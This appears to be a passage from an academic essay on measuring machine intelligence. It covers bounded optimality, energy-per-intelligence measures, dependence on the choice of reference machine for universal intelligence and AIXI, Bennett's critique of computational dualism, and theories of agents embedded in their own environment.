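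If P and Q were the only programs available, Q would be bounded-optimal on the slow machine and P on the fast one. But the slow machine could do better with a program that looks up Q's six routes and calculates the other two, which takes at most 4 seconds. This program reaches all eight rooms on either machine if it fits in memory. So the best program doesn't have to change with the machine, even though the better of P and Q does.

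Russell and Subramanian showed how to find the best program in a simple case where the agent has several decision procedures, each with a running time and a *quality*, which is the expected reward for following its advice. A program runs some of these procedures in order. When the deadline arrives, the agent follows the best advice it has.

If the agent knows the deadline, it should run only the highest-quality procedure that will finish in time. If each second of delay instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount *c*, it should run the procedure with the highest value of quality − *c* × running time. If the deadline is random and the agent learns of it only when it arrives, the best program may be a sequence that starts with a quick procedure, so that the agent has some advice to act on if the deadline comes early. Russell and Subramanian give an efficient method for finding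 the best sequence.

In one of their examples, a procedure with quality 0.5 takes 5 seconds and another with quality 0.7 takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. On the original machine, the 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The other finishes three times in ten and is worth 0.21. We can repeat the calculation for a machine that runs twice as fast:

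| Procedure | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 0.5, takes 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Quality 0.7, takes 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The procedures change places, just as P and Q do, because the faster machine more often lets the slower and better procedure finish.

A better program can improve an agent's performance on the same hardware. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that reads the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks to choose from, of which the slower ones were more accurate. When letters arrived about every ten seconds, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same machine.

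Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove for complicated agents, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser version. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if, for some fixed number *k*, it does at least as well on a machine *k* times as fast as any other program does on the original machine. This has to hold in the worst case for all sufficiently complex environments. Under this definition, speed differences of a fixed factor don't matter, as is often the case when computer scientists compare algorithms.

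In the hall, P meets this condition with *k* = 2, because doubling its speed lets it reach every room. Q doesn't meet it for any *k*, since the combined program reaches eight rooms on the slow machine and Q never reaches more than six. The definition thus distinguishes a program that only needs a faster machine from one that needs rewriting.

Their main theorem concerns agents that don't know the deadline in advance. They build a *universal program* by joining the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. It runs these in order, and the agent follows the best advice it has when the deadline arrives. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program does at least as well as any program on the original machine, whenever the deadline comes.

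To see why, suppose the deadline falls between 4 and 8 seconds. No program on the original machine can do better in that time than the best program for an 8-second deadline. On that machine, the universal program would finish running this best program after at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. The faster machine needs at most 3.75 seconds, so it finishes before the deadline. The same argument holds for later deadlines, because the times always add up to less than four times the deadline.

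If the component programs are themselves only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the machine must be faster still, by the largest factor that any of them requires. The universal program must also have a way to stop, either when it receives a signal that the deadline has come or when its advice reaches a set quality. Under these conditions, running on a machine that is faster by a fixed factor can make up for the agent not knowing the deadline.

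Bounded optimality lets us compare programs fairly, such as Yudkowsky's 40-bit and 80-bit minds, by running them on the same computer. But a program's score can change from one machine to another. Russell and Subramanian expected good designs to remain good over a fairly wide range of speeds, as long as the machine was neither so small that every change mattered nor so powerful that it could compute perfect decisions. Where that is true, we can rank programs without specifying the machine exactly.

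### Charging for energy

A faster machine usually needs more power, so some researchers divide an agent's achievements by the energy it uses. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, scores a system by a weighted sum of its success on a list of tasks, and then calculates:

watts per intelligence = power ÷ intelligence score = energy ÷ (time × intelligence score)

A lower figure means a more efficient system. Perrier calculates it for an algorithm and its hardware together, because the same algorithm can complete more tasks in the same time on a faster chip.

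He also derives a lower limit from *Landauer's principle*, a law of physics according to which erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit is:

watts per intelligence ≥ *c* × *F* ÷ (α × time)

Here *c* is Landauer's minimum energy per bit erased. *F* is the overhead, the ratio of the energy the system uses to that minimum. The yield, α, is the most intelligence the system can get from each bit it erases. *F* and α don't neatly separate the hardware's contribution from the algorithm's, because *F* depends on both. For example, a graphics chip has a low overhead only when it runs algorithms suited to it. Perrier assumes, without proof, that a system's score can't exceed α times the number of bits it has to erase.

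Dividing by power can favor slower systems if systems can take different amounts of time. Suppose two machines complete the same tasks using 100 joules each, but one takes 10 seconds and the other takes 100. The first uses 10 watts and the second 1 watt, so the slower machine seems ten times as efficient, although it used the same energy and finished later. To prevent this, we have to test both machines over the same period.

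Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, divide empowerment by energy instead:

empowerment per joule = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *O*) ÷ expected energy cost of *A*

As before, *I*(*A*; *O*) is the information that the agent's actions carry into its later observations. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting all the energy the agent uses, including the energy for computing and sensing.

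We can apply both measures to P and Q if we suppose that the slow machine uses 10 watts and the fast one 30 watts for the full eight seconds. The intelligence score is the share of the eight rooms that the robot can reach in time:

| Program and machine | Score | Watts per intelligence | Bits of control per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, slow | 0.75 | 13.3 | 0.032 |
| P, slow | 0.50 | 20.0 | 0.025 |
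| P, fast | 1.00 | 30.0 | 0.013 |
| Q, fast | 0.75 | 40.0 | 0.011 |

Both measures rank P on the fast machine third, even though it is the only robot that can reach every room. This ranking would be useful to someone trying to save electricity, but not to someone who needs a robot that can get into any room. The two programs use the same energy as each other on either machine, so dividing by energy doesn't change their order.

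The last column counts only the rooms that each program would reach. Takahashi and Hayashi don't intend empowerment as a score for a particular program, so P and Q would both have 3 bits by their definition.

The ratio is also unreliable when an action uses no energy. Suppose a robot can either stay still, using no energy, or move, using 100 joules, and we can always tell which it did. If it moves half the time, it conveys 1 bit for an average of 50 joules, or 0.02 bits per joule. If it moves one time in a hundred, it conveys only 0.08 bits but uses just 1 joule on average, so its efficiency is four times as high. The ratio keeps growing as the robot moves less often. Counting the energy it uses while standing still would prevent this. Takahashi and Hayashi prefer to report the most empowerment the agent can get within each energy limit, instead of a single ratio.

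They also measure how much an agent learns per joule, for example by comparing two language models from the Pythia family that were trained on the same data. The larger model predicts text better, needing 2.98 bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word), compared with 3.44 for the smaller. This saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the improvement is about 0.1 bits per joule.

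But if the chips had been twice as efficient, the figure would have doubled without any change to the models. It would also have doubled if Takahashi and Hayashi had tested the models on twice as much text. They accept that such figures are meaningful only when everyone uses the same test and counts energy the same way.

An October 2026 critique argues that energy measures are valuable but don't define intelligence. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) points out that crystals, flames and hurricanes also create or maintain order. To exclude them, he counts only information that helps a system predict or control what matters to its survival or goals. He then divides the useful information a system gains by the energy it dissipates while learning.

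In his example, a hidden bit determines which action is safe, and a second bit is irrelevant. Three agents train for eight rounds. One learns the hidden bit, another memorises every combination of the two bits, and the last stores only the irrelevant one:

| What the agent stores | Useful bits | Minimum bits erased | Useful bits per bit erased | Success in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
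| The hidden bit | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 100% |
| Both bits | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 54% |
| The irrelevant bit | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0% |

The first and last agents store the same amount of information and use the same energy, but only the first has learned anything useful. The second agent would score highest on a measure that counted all stored information.

This objection is stronger against measures of learning than against Perrier's measure, which already excludes information that doesn't help with tasks. It also brings back the problem of goals, since someone has to decide what matters to the system, as Djordjevic accepts. His efficiency measure isn't meant to rate a finished agent, because an agent that has stopped learning scores zero however capable it is. He therefore measures capability separately, as the agent's average success across many environments. This separation may be the most useful part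 of his proposal for a definition based on control, because it lets us say both that P can reach more rooms on the fast machine and that it uses more energy per room, without having to combine the two.

### Chips and algorithms in current AI

Developers of AI models change their hardware and their algorithms at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that better training methods let models become more capable with the same amount of computing or less, according to the Taiwanese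 newspaper Liberty Times (2026).

This is good evidence that software can improve without more computing power, but it doesn't show that computing power matters little. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the figures, pointed out that they cover most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more.

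Kaplan also published a graph of Anthropic's *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The graph excludes improvements from the later stage, in which the model learns to solve problems and write code by reinforcement learning. But it doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power, because either can lower the loss.

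Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, put more weight on hardware in its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, calling greater computing power "the key to AI progress". This may conflict less with Kaplan's account than it seems to. If researchers need large computers to discover and test better algorithms, some algorithmic progress also depends on hardware.

An algorithm's value can also depend on the size of the computer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help only slightly, or even do harm, in training a small model, but help much more in training a large one. He illustrates this with invented numbers for *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient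 at 10²⁵. An algorithm that does harm at a small scale but helps at a large one switches rank with its predecessor, just as P does with Q. We then can't say how much better the new algorithm is without specifying the amount of computing power.

Falling prices reflect even more causes. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability was falling about 13-fold a year, but estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found the cost of reaching the same score fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. The savings could come from a better algorithm, a smaller model or a more efficient chip. A company could also lower its price by accepting less profit, without changing the program or the machine.

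## Can a program be intelligent apart from the machine that runs it?

Universal intelligence ignores how fast an agent runs, but the score still depends on a computer. An environment gets more weight the shorter its description is, and the length depends on the *reference machine*, the universal computer for which we write the descriptions. (A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run.)

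In the example with three buildings, the specialist robot succeeded only in the first, which took 1 bit to describe, while the generalist earned 0.55 in each. On another reference machine, the first building might take 3 bits to describe and the third only 1:

| Reference machine | Weight of the first building | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
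| Lengths 1 and 3 swapped | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.48 |

The order reverses, although neither robot behaves any differently.

The usual reassurance is the *invariance theorem*, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states as:

|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_U′(*x*)| ≤ *c*

*K*_U(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* on machine U. The constant *c* depends on the machines U and U′ but not on *x*. It exists because each machine can run a translator for the other's programs. If a 100-bit translator lets U run programs written for U′, the shortest program for any *x* is at most 100 bits longer on U than on U′.

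The constant matters most for short descriptions, since 100 extra bits hardly matter in a description of a million bits. Universal intelligence gives the most weight to environments with short descriptions. A difference of *c* bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^*c*, which is 4 for the buildings and more than 10³⁰ for a 100-bit translator.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, and suggested allowing only machines with simple designs. They reported that natural choices of machine made little difference to the ranking of the simple agents they compared. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the formula into a practical test, acknowledges that there is no standard machine and that the choice matters for agents of limited ability. One option it considers is a machine with three-dimensional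 space and basic physics built in, which would make environments like ours easier to describe.

### Badly chosen machines

AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, also uses a reference machine. It first gives every computable environment a probability, which is higher for environments with shorter descriptions on that machine. It then updates the probabilities as it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

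An agent that only makes predictions can recover from a bad choice of machine. It sees the next item in a sequence whatever it guessed, so changing the machine changes the limit on its total errors by only a constant. An agent that acts, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of machine can make one such agent, AIXI, perform very poorly.

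Suppose a robot chooses a room every day, and each room's reward is its number divided by eight, from 0.125 in room 1 to 1 in room 8. Leike and Hutter's method produces a reference machine that assigns about 99% of the probability to an environment where leaving room 1 means zero reward forever. If AIXI controls the robot and has seen room 1's reward, its expected daily reward is 0.125 if it stays and at most 0.01 if it leaves, even if every other room might give the full reward. So AIXI stays, and because room 1 looks the same in that environment as in the ordinary one, it never learns that leaving is safe.

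Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. They proved that one exists for any policy a computer could follow. AIXI sticks to the policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so is above some minimum, which we can make as small as we like. The translators can be short, too. In the example, running the ordinary machine's programs on the bad one takes only about seven extra bits. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy, which is also short for a policy like "stay in room 1".

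A commenter on the forum post *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* imagined an AIXI that only outputs "I am stupid". Its operators could try to make it stop by withholding all reward until it expected almost none from continuing. But if the minimum expected reward needed to keep it going were small enough, an occasional accidental reward could be sufficient.

Leike and Hutter found another bad machine for an AIXI with a limited lifetime. It works as if the robot chose left or right every day and a fresh coin toss decided whether to reverse its command. The robot then has no reason to prefer either direction, so every policy is optimal. This machine is unnatural because its shortest program has more bits than the agent's life has steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a machine that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from acting at all.

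The same freedom lets us move an agent's score almost anywhere. If we keep the usual measure but build AIXI on a bad machine, it can score as close as we like to the minimum. We can also keep AIXI and change the measure, giving nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the full reward. AIXI then scores almost 0, while an agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1. For any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum.

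These results show only that some machines behave this way, and those machines are contrived. One participant in the forum discussion expected an ordinary, unmodified programming language such as C++ to avoid the problem, but acknowledged that nobody had proved this. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. We could require short translators to and from a machine we trust, but we would still have to choose that machine. The proofs show that the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that two ordinary languages would agree about a chess program and a rat, though they don't show that the languages would disagree.

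More exploration would help AIXI overcome a bad starting point. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp that explores deliberately, and whose average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up, whichever machine it uses. But it has to try actions that it estimates are probably very harmful or dangerous, and it can still enter a trap it can't leave. Another proposal from the forum is a learning phase in which operators force the agent to try things. A critic asked what would happen if the agent began with a strong belief that blowing up the sun would have wonderful results, since no safe training phase could correct that belief.

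### Software and its interpreter

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the trouble goes well beyond AIXI. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the very idea of intelligent software is flawed, because software does nothing until something interprets it. He writes success as:

success = f₃(f₂(f₁))

Here f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter and f₃ is the environment, including whoever judges the result. Suppose a program prints the number 8. One machine sends a robot to the room with that number, while another first subtracts the number from 9. The same program then sends the robot to room 8 on one machine and room 1 on the other. Bennett concludes that a claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective.

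Bennett calls the mistake *computational dualism*, after René Descartes's theory that mind and body are separate substances that interact through the pineal gland. He thinks that in AI, software has replaced the mind and a Turing machine has replaced the gland. In his view, software is only a configuration of hardware.

His alternative describes the mind, the body and their surroundings in the same terms:

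- A *state* is a way the whole environment can be, and a *fact* is the set of states in which something is true.
- An *abstraction layer* is a stock of facts, such as everything that can be true of one particular computer.
- A *statement* is a set of these facts that can all be true together. Its *completions* are the statements that contain all its facts, with or without others.
- A *task* consists of some incomplete statements, the inputs, and the completions of them that count as correct.
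- A *policy* is a statement that limits which completions the system can produce.

This list contains no separate program. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise, which means learning a larger task from as few examples of it as possible. He recommends doing this by choosing the *weakest* policy that fits the examples, which is the one with the most completions.

Suppose a robot has twice found that the right door had a green lamp, both times on a Monday. Both "the door has a green lamp and it is Monday" and "the door has a green lamp" fit these examples. The second statement is weaker because it also has completions in which the day is Tuesday. If all tasks are equally likely, weaker policies are more likely to be correct for the larger task, and Bennett proved that no other way of choosing a policy needs fewer examples than choosing the weakest one that fits.

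A policy's length depends on the available vocabulary, so a weaker policy isn't necessarily shorter. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that if the vocabulary included every possible fact, any policy could be stated as a single fact, so all policies would be equally simple. He also reports that, in experiments, choosing weak policies instead of short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%.

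Weakness avoids the problem of description length, but it still depends on what we choose to count. In a fixed abstraction layer, the number of completions depends on which facts that layer includes. If we include every fact, the number depends on how finely we divide the environment into states. Bennett treats all tasks as equally likely because he thinks anything else would imply that the environment favors some goals. But splitting room 1 into a hundred cubicles creates many new tasks, and counting them equally is as much a choice as picking a programming language.

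Bennett's approach also counts what a robot's body makes possible. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), he calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the other's tasks and more. Robot B, which has the key, can complete every task that robot A can, plus tasks in six other rooms, so B is more adaptable even though both robots run the same program. This suits someone who wants to know what a whole robot can do, but it abandons McCarthy's aim of isolating the computational part of achieving goals.

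Bennett derives an upper limit on intelligence, which an agent would reach by choosing the best vocabulary and the weakest correct policy together. Physical systems can't reach it, because their vocabularies are finite. He infers that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. But we can't tell from this limit how close to it a machine could get, or whether people are near it.

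### From reference machines to real computers

Bennett's argument moves from Leike and Hutter's reference machines to physical hardware, which is different. In their proofs, the reference machine determines which environments AIXI considers likely and how much each one counts toward the score. AIXI doesn't run on the reference machine, and no computer could run AIXI. Changing AIXI's reference machine produces an agent with different expectations, and usually a different policy, rather than moving the same agent to new hardware.

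It also doesn't matter what a reference machine is made of. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that if two machines always give the same output for the same input, every string has the same complexity on both. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing a code for writing descriptions, so a valve computer and a silicon chip that use the same code are interchangeable.

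This suggests a reply to Bennett. A programming language specifies what each instruction does, so every computer that follows the specification produces the same outputs from the same program and inputs. The machine that subtracts from 9 has changed the meaning of an instruction. Once we fix the language, f₂(f₁) is the same on every computer that follows it, and we can compare programs without choosing a particular computer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam relied on the same idea in the 1960s and 1970s. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), he held that different hardware can realise the same Turing machine, and different organisms the same psychological state.

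Bennett is still right that a string of bits has no ability without a language to give it meaning, but that is a reason to assess a program together with its language, not with a particular piece of hardware. However, the reply covers only what the program outputs, not when, and a late answer can leave the robot outside a closed door. It also holds only if the computer keeps working as specified. A robot may overheat its processor, run out of power or meet someone who rewrites its memory. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) rejects the idea of universal intelligence as an abstract algorithm for this kind of reason, and defines intelligence relative to a physical agent with limited memory, computing power and bandwidth.

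### Moving the agent into its environment

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already tried to include these dangers in a measure of intelligence. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they start with the usual agent, which stands outside its environment, and move it inside in stages.

They first combine universal intelligence with bounded optimality. The agent gets a fixed number of computing steps for each action and a fixed amount of memory for its program and its computations. Each time it acts, it also chooses the program it will run next, so it can rewrite itself, but nothing else can change its memory.

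Next, they put the agent's program and memory in the environment. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines what the program actually becomes. The agent no longer needs separate observations, because the environment can write whatever the agent learns directly into the agent's memory. An unlimited computer outside the environment still runs the agent's program.

At this stage, how a program is written can affect how well it does. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent, there is an environment that always gives it zero reward and gives every other agent the full reward. For instance, a guard could read each robot's code and turn away one particular program while admitting another with exactly the same outputs. Comparing programs by their outputs, as the reply to Bennett does, is therefore no longer enough.

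In the last stage, the environment also does the computing. The agent needs no separate time limit, since it can compute only as much as its surroundings allow. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as:

best start = the π₁ of at most *l* bits that maximises the expected sum over *t* of γ(*t*) × *u*(π₁ … π_*t*)

π₁ is the agent's starting program, and π_*t* is what it has become by step *t*. The utility function *u* scores the history so far, and γ(*t*) determines how much step *t* counts. The limit *l* is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. It applies only at the start, and the agent can grow afterwards.

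Orseau and Ring's example uses a *cellular automaton* such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent begins as a square of cells, part of which is a pattern called its heart. The agent scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may have to detect gliders and learn to avoid them.

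In this world, we can't move the agent's program to another machine and leave everything else the same. The cells that store the program also run it, so a glider that hits them damages both the program and the machine.

Because the computer is now part of the environment, the agent can also improve it. Program P, which calculates its routes, reached only four rooms in time on the slow machine but all eight on the fast one. If a faster processor is lying in the hall and P's robot spends the evening installing it, the robot can reach all eight rooms the next day. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality treats the machine as given, but here P has improved the machine through its own actions. The improvement required both that somebody leave the processor there and that P install it, so we can't credit it to the hardware alone or to P alone.

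### What is left to score?

Once the automaton starts running, the boundary around the agent may disappear. The agent's core may drift away from the original square, and cells from outside may become part of the agent. Orseau and Ring suggest that π_*t* may be just a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates. That window could even cover the whole grid, for example if the goal were to maximize the number of live cells. They leave open which part of the computation is the agent.

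Orseau and Ring's formula still gives a score, because it needs only a starting pattern, a utility function and the probabilities of what the environment does. It measures how well things turn out if the programmers choose that pattern. This is a kind of exercised control, but not necessarily the pattern's own ability. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live cells stays the same forever if nothing hits it. A heart of that shape on an empty grid would get a perfect score without detecting or deciding anything. The score is evidence of intelligence only if the environment is demanding. Orseau and Ring admit that we know too little about the universe to fill in its probabilities, and if we use a universal distribution instead, we need a reference machine again.

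Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, remove that choice by using the environment itself as the reference machine. Their agent is also a pattern inside something like the Game of Life, but it keeps a boundary through which inputs and outputs pass. They score its *interactivity*:

interactivity = *K*(future behaviour) − *K*(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

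An agent's behaviour includes both its inputs and its outputs. An agent scores highly on interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but much easier to describe for someone who knows its past. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent with more capacity can be more interactive.

Interactivity needs no goal, but it doesn't measure control over anything outside the agent. In an experiment on interactivity, the agents observed only their own actions. One kind of neural network sustained a changing but learnable wave of actions and scored high without affecting any surroundings. Using the environment as the reference machine also puts the scores of agents in different environments on different scales.

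An agent inside its environment also has to reason about itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by scoring every possible agent and selecting the best, however it reasons. That is enough for a definition, but someone building such an agent needs to know how it could work. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself, because its model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent.

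Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found a further difficulty for agents that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is safe. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually, and trusts its future self to act only on sound proofs. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later. Waiting seems fine every day, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that uses standard mathematics, which can't prove its own reliability, avoids this trap but can't approve even obviously safe changes to itself. Fallenstein and Soares offer only partial solutions, one of which lets the agent rewrite itself a fixed number of times, such as seven.

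*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. In an example from the paper, two copies of an AI must each choose whether to cooperate. Each would gain by refusing, whatever the other did, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. An agent that regards its choice as separate from the world refuses, while one that predicts itself as part of the world treats its choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and cooperates. The choice is evidence because the copies run the same program, even if they run it on different computers. So it can be useful to describe a program apart from any one machine, even for agents inside their environment.

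We still have to decide where the agent ends. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on a *reference frame*, which includes a boundary around the agent and a rule for what counts as its goal. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or of the surroundings. Similarly, robot B has more control than A if we count the key as part of B, but not if we count it as part of the hall.

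*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That seems too strong. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but anyone can check it once we choose the road as the reference. Similarly, two people who agree on a boundary, a goal and an environment can check how well a robot achieves the goal, though they may still have no reason to choose that boundary over another.
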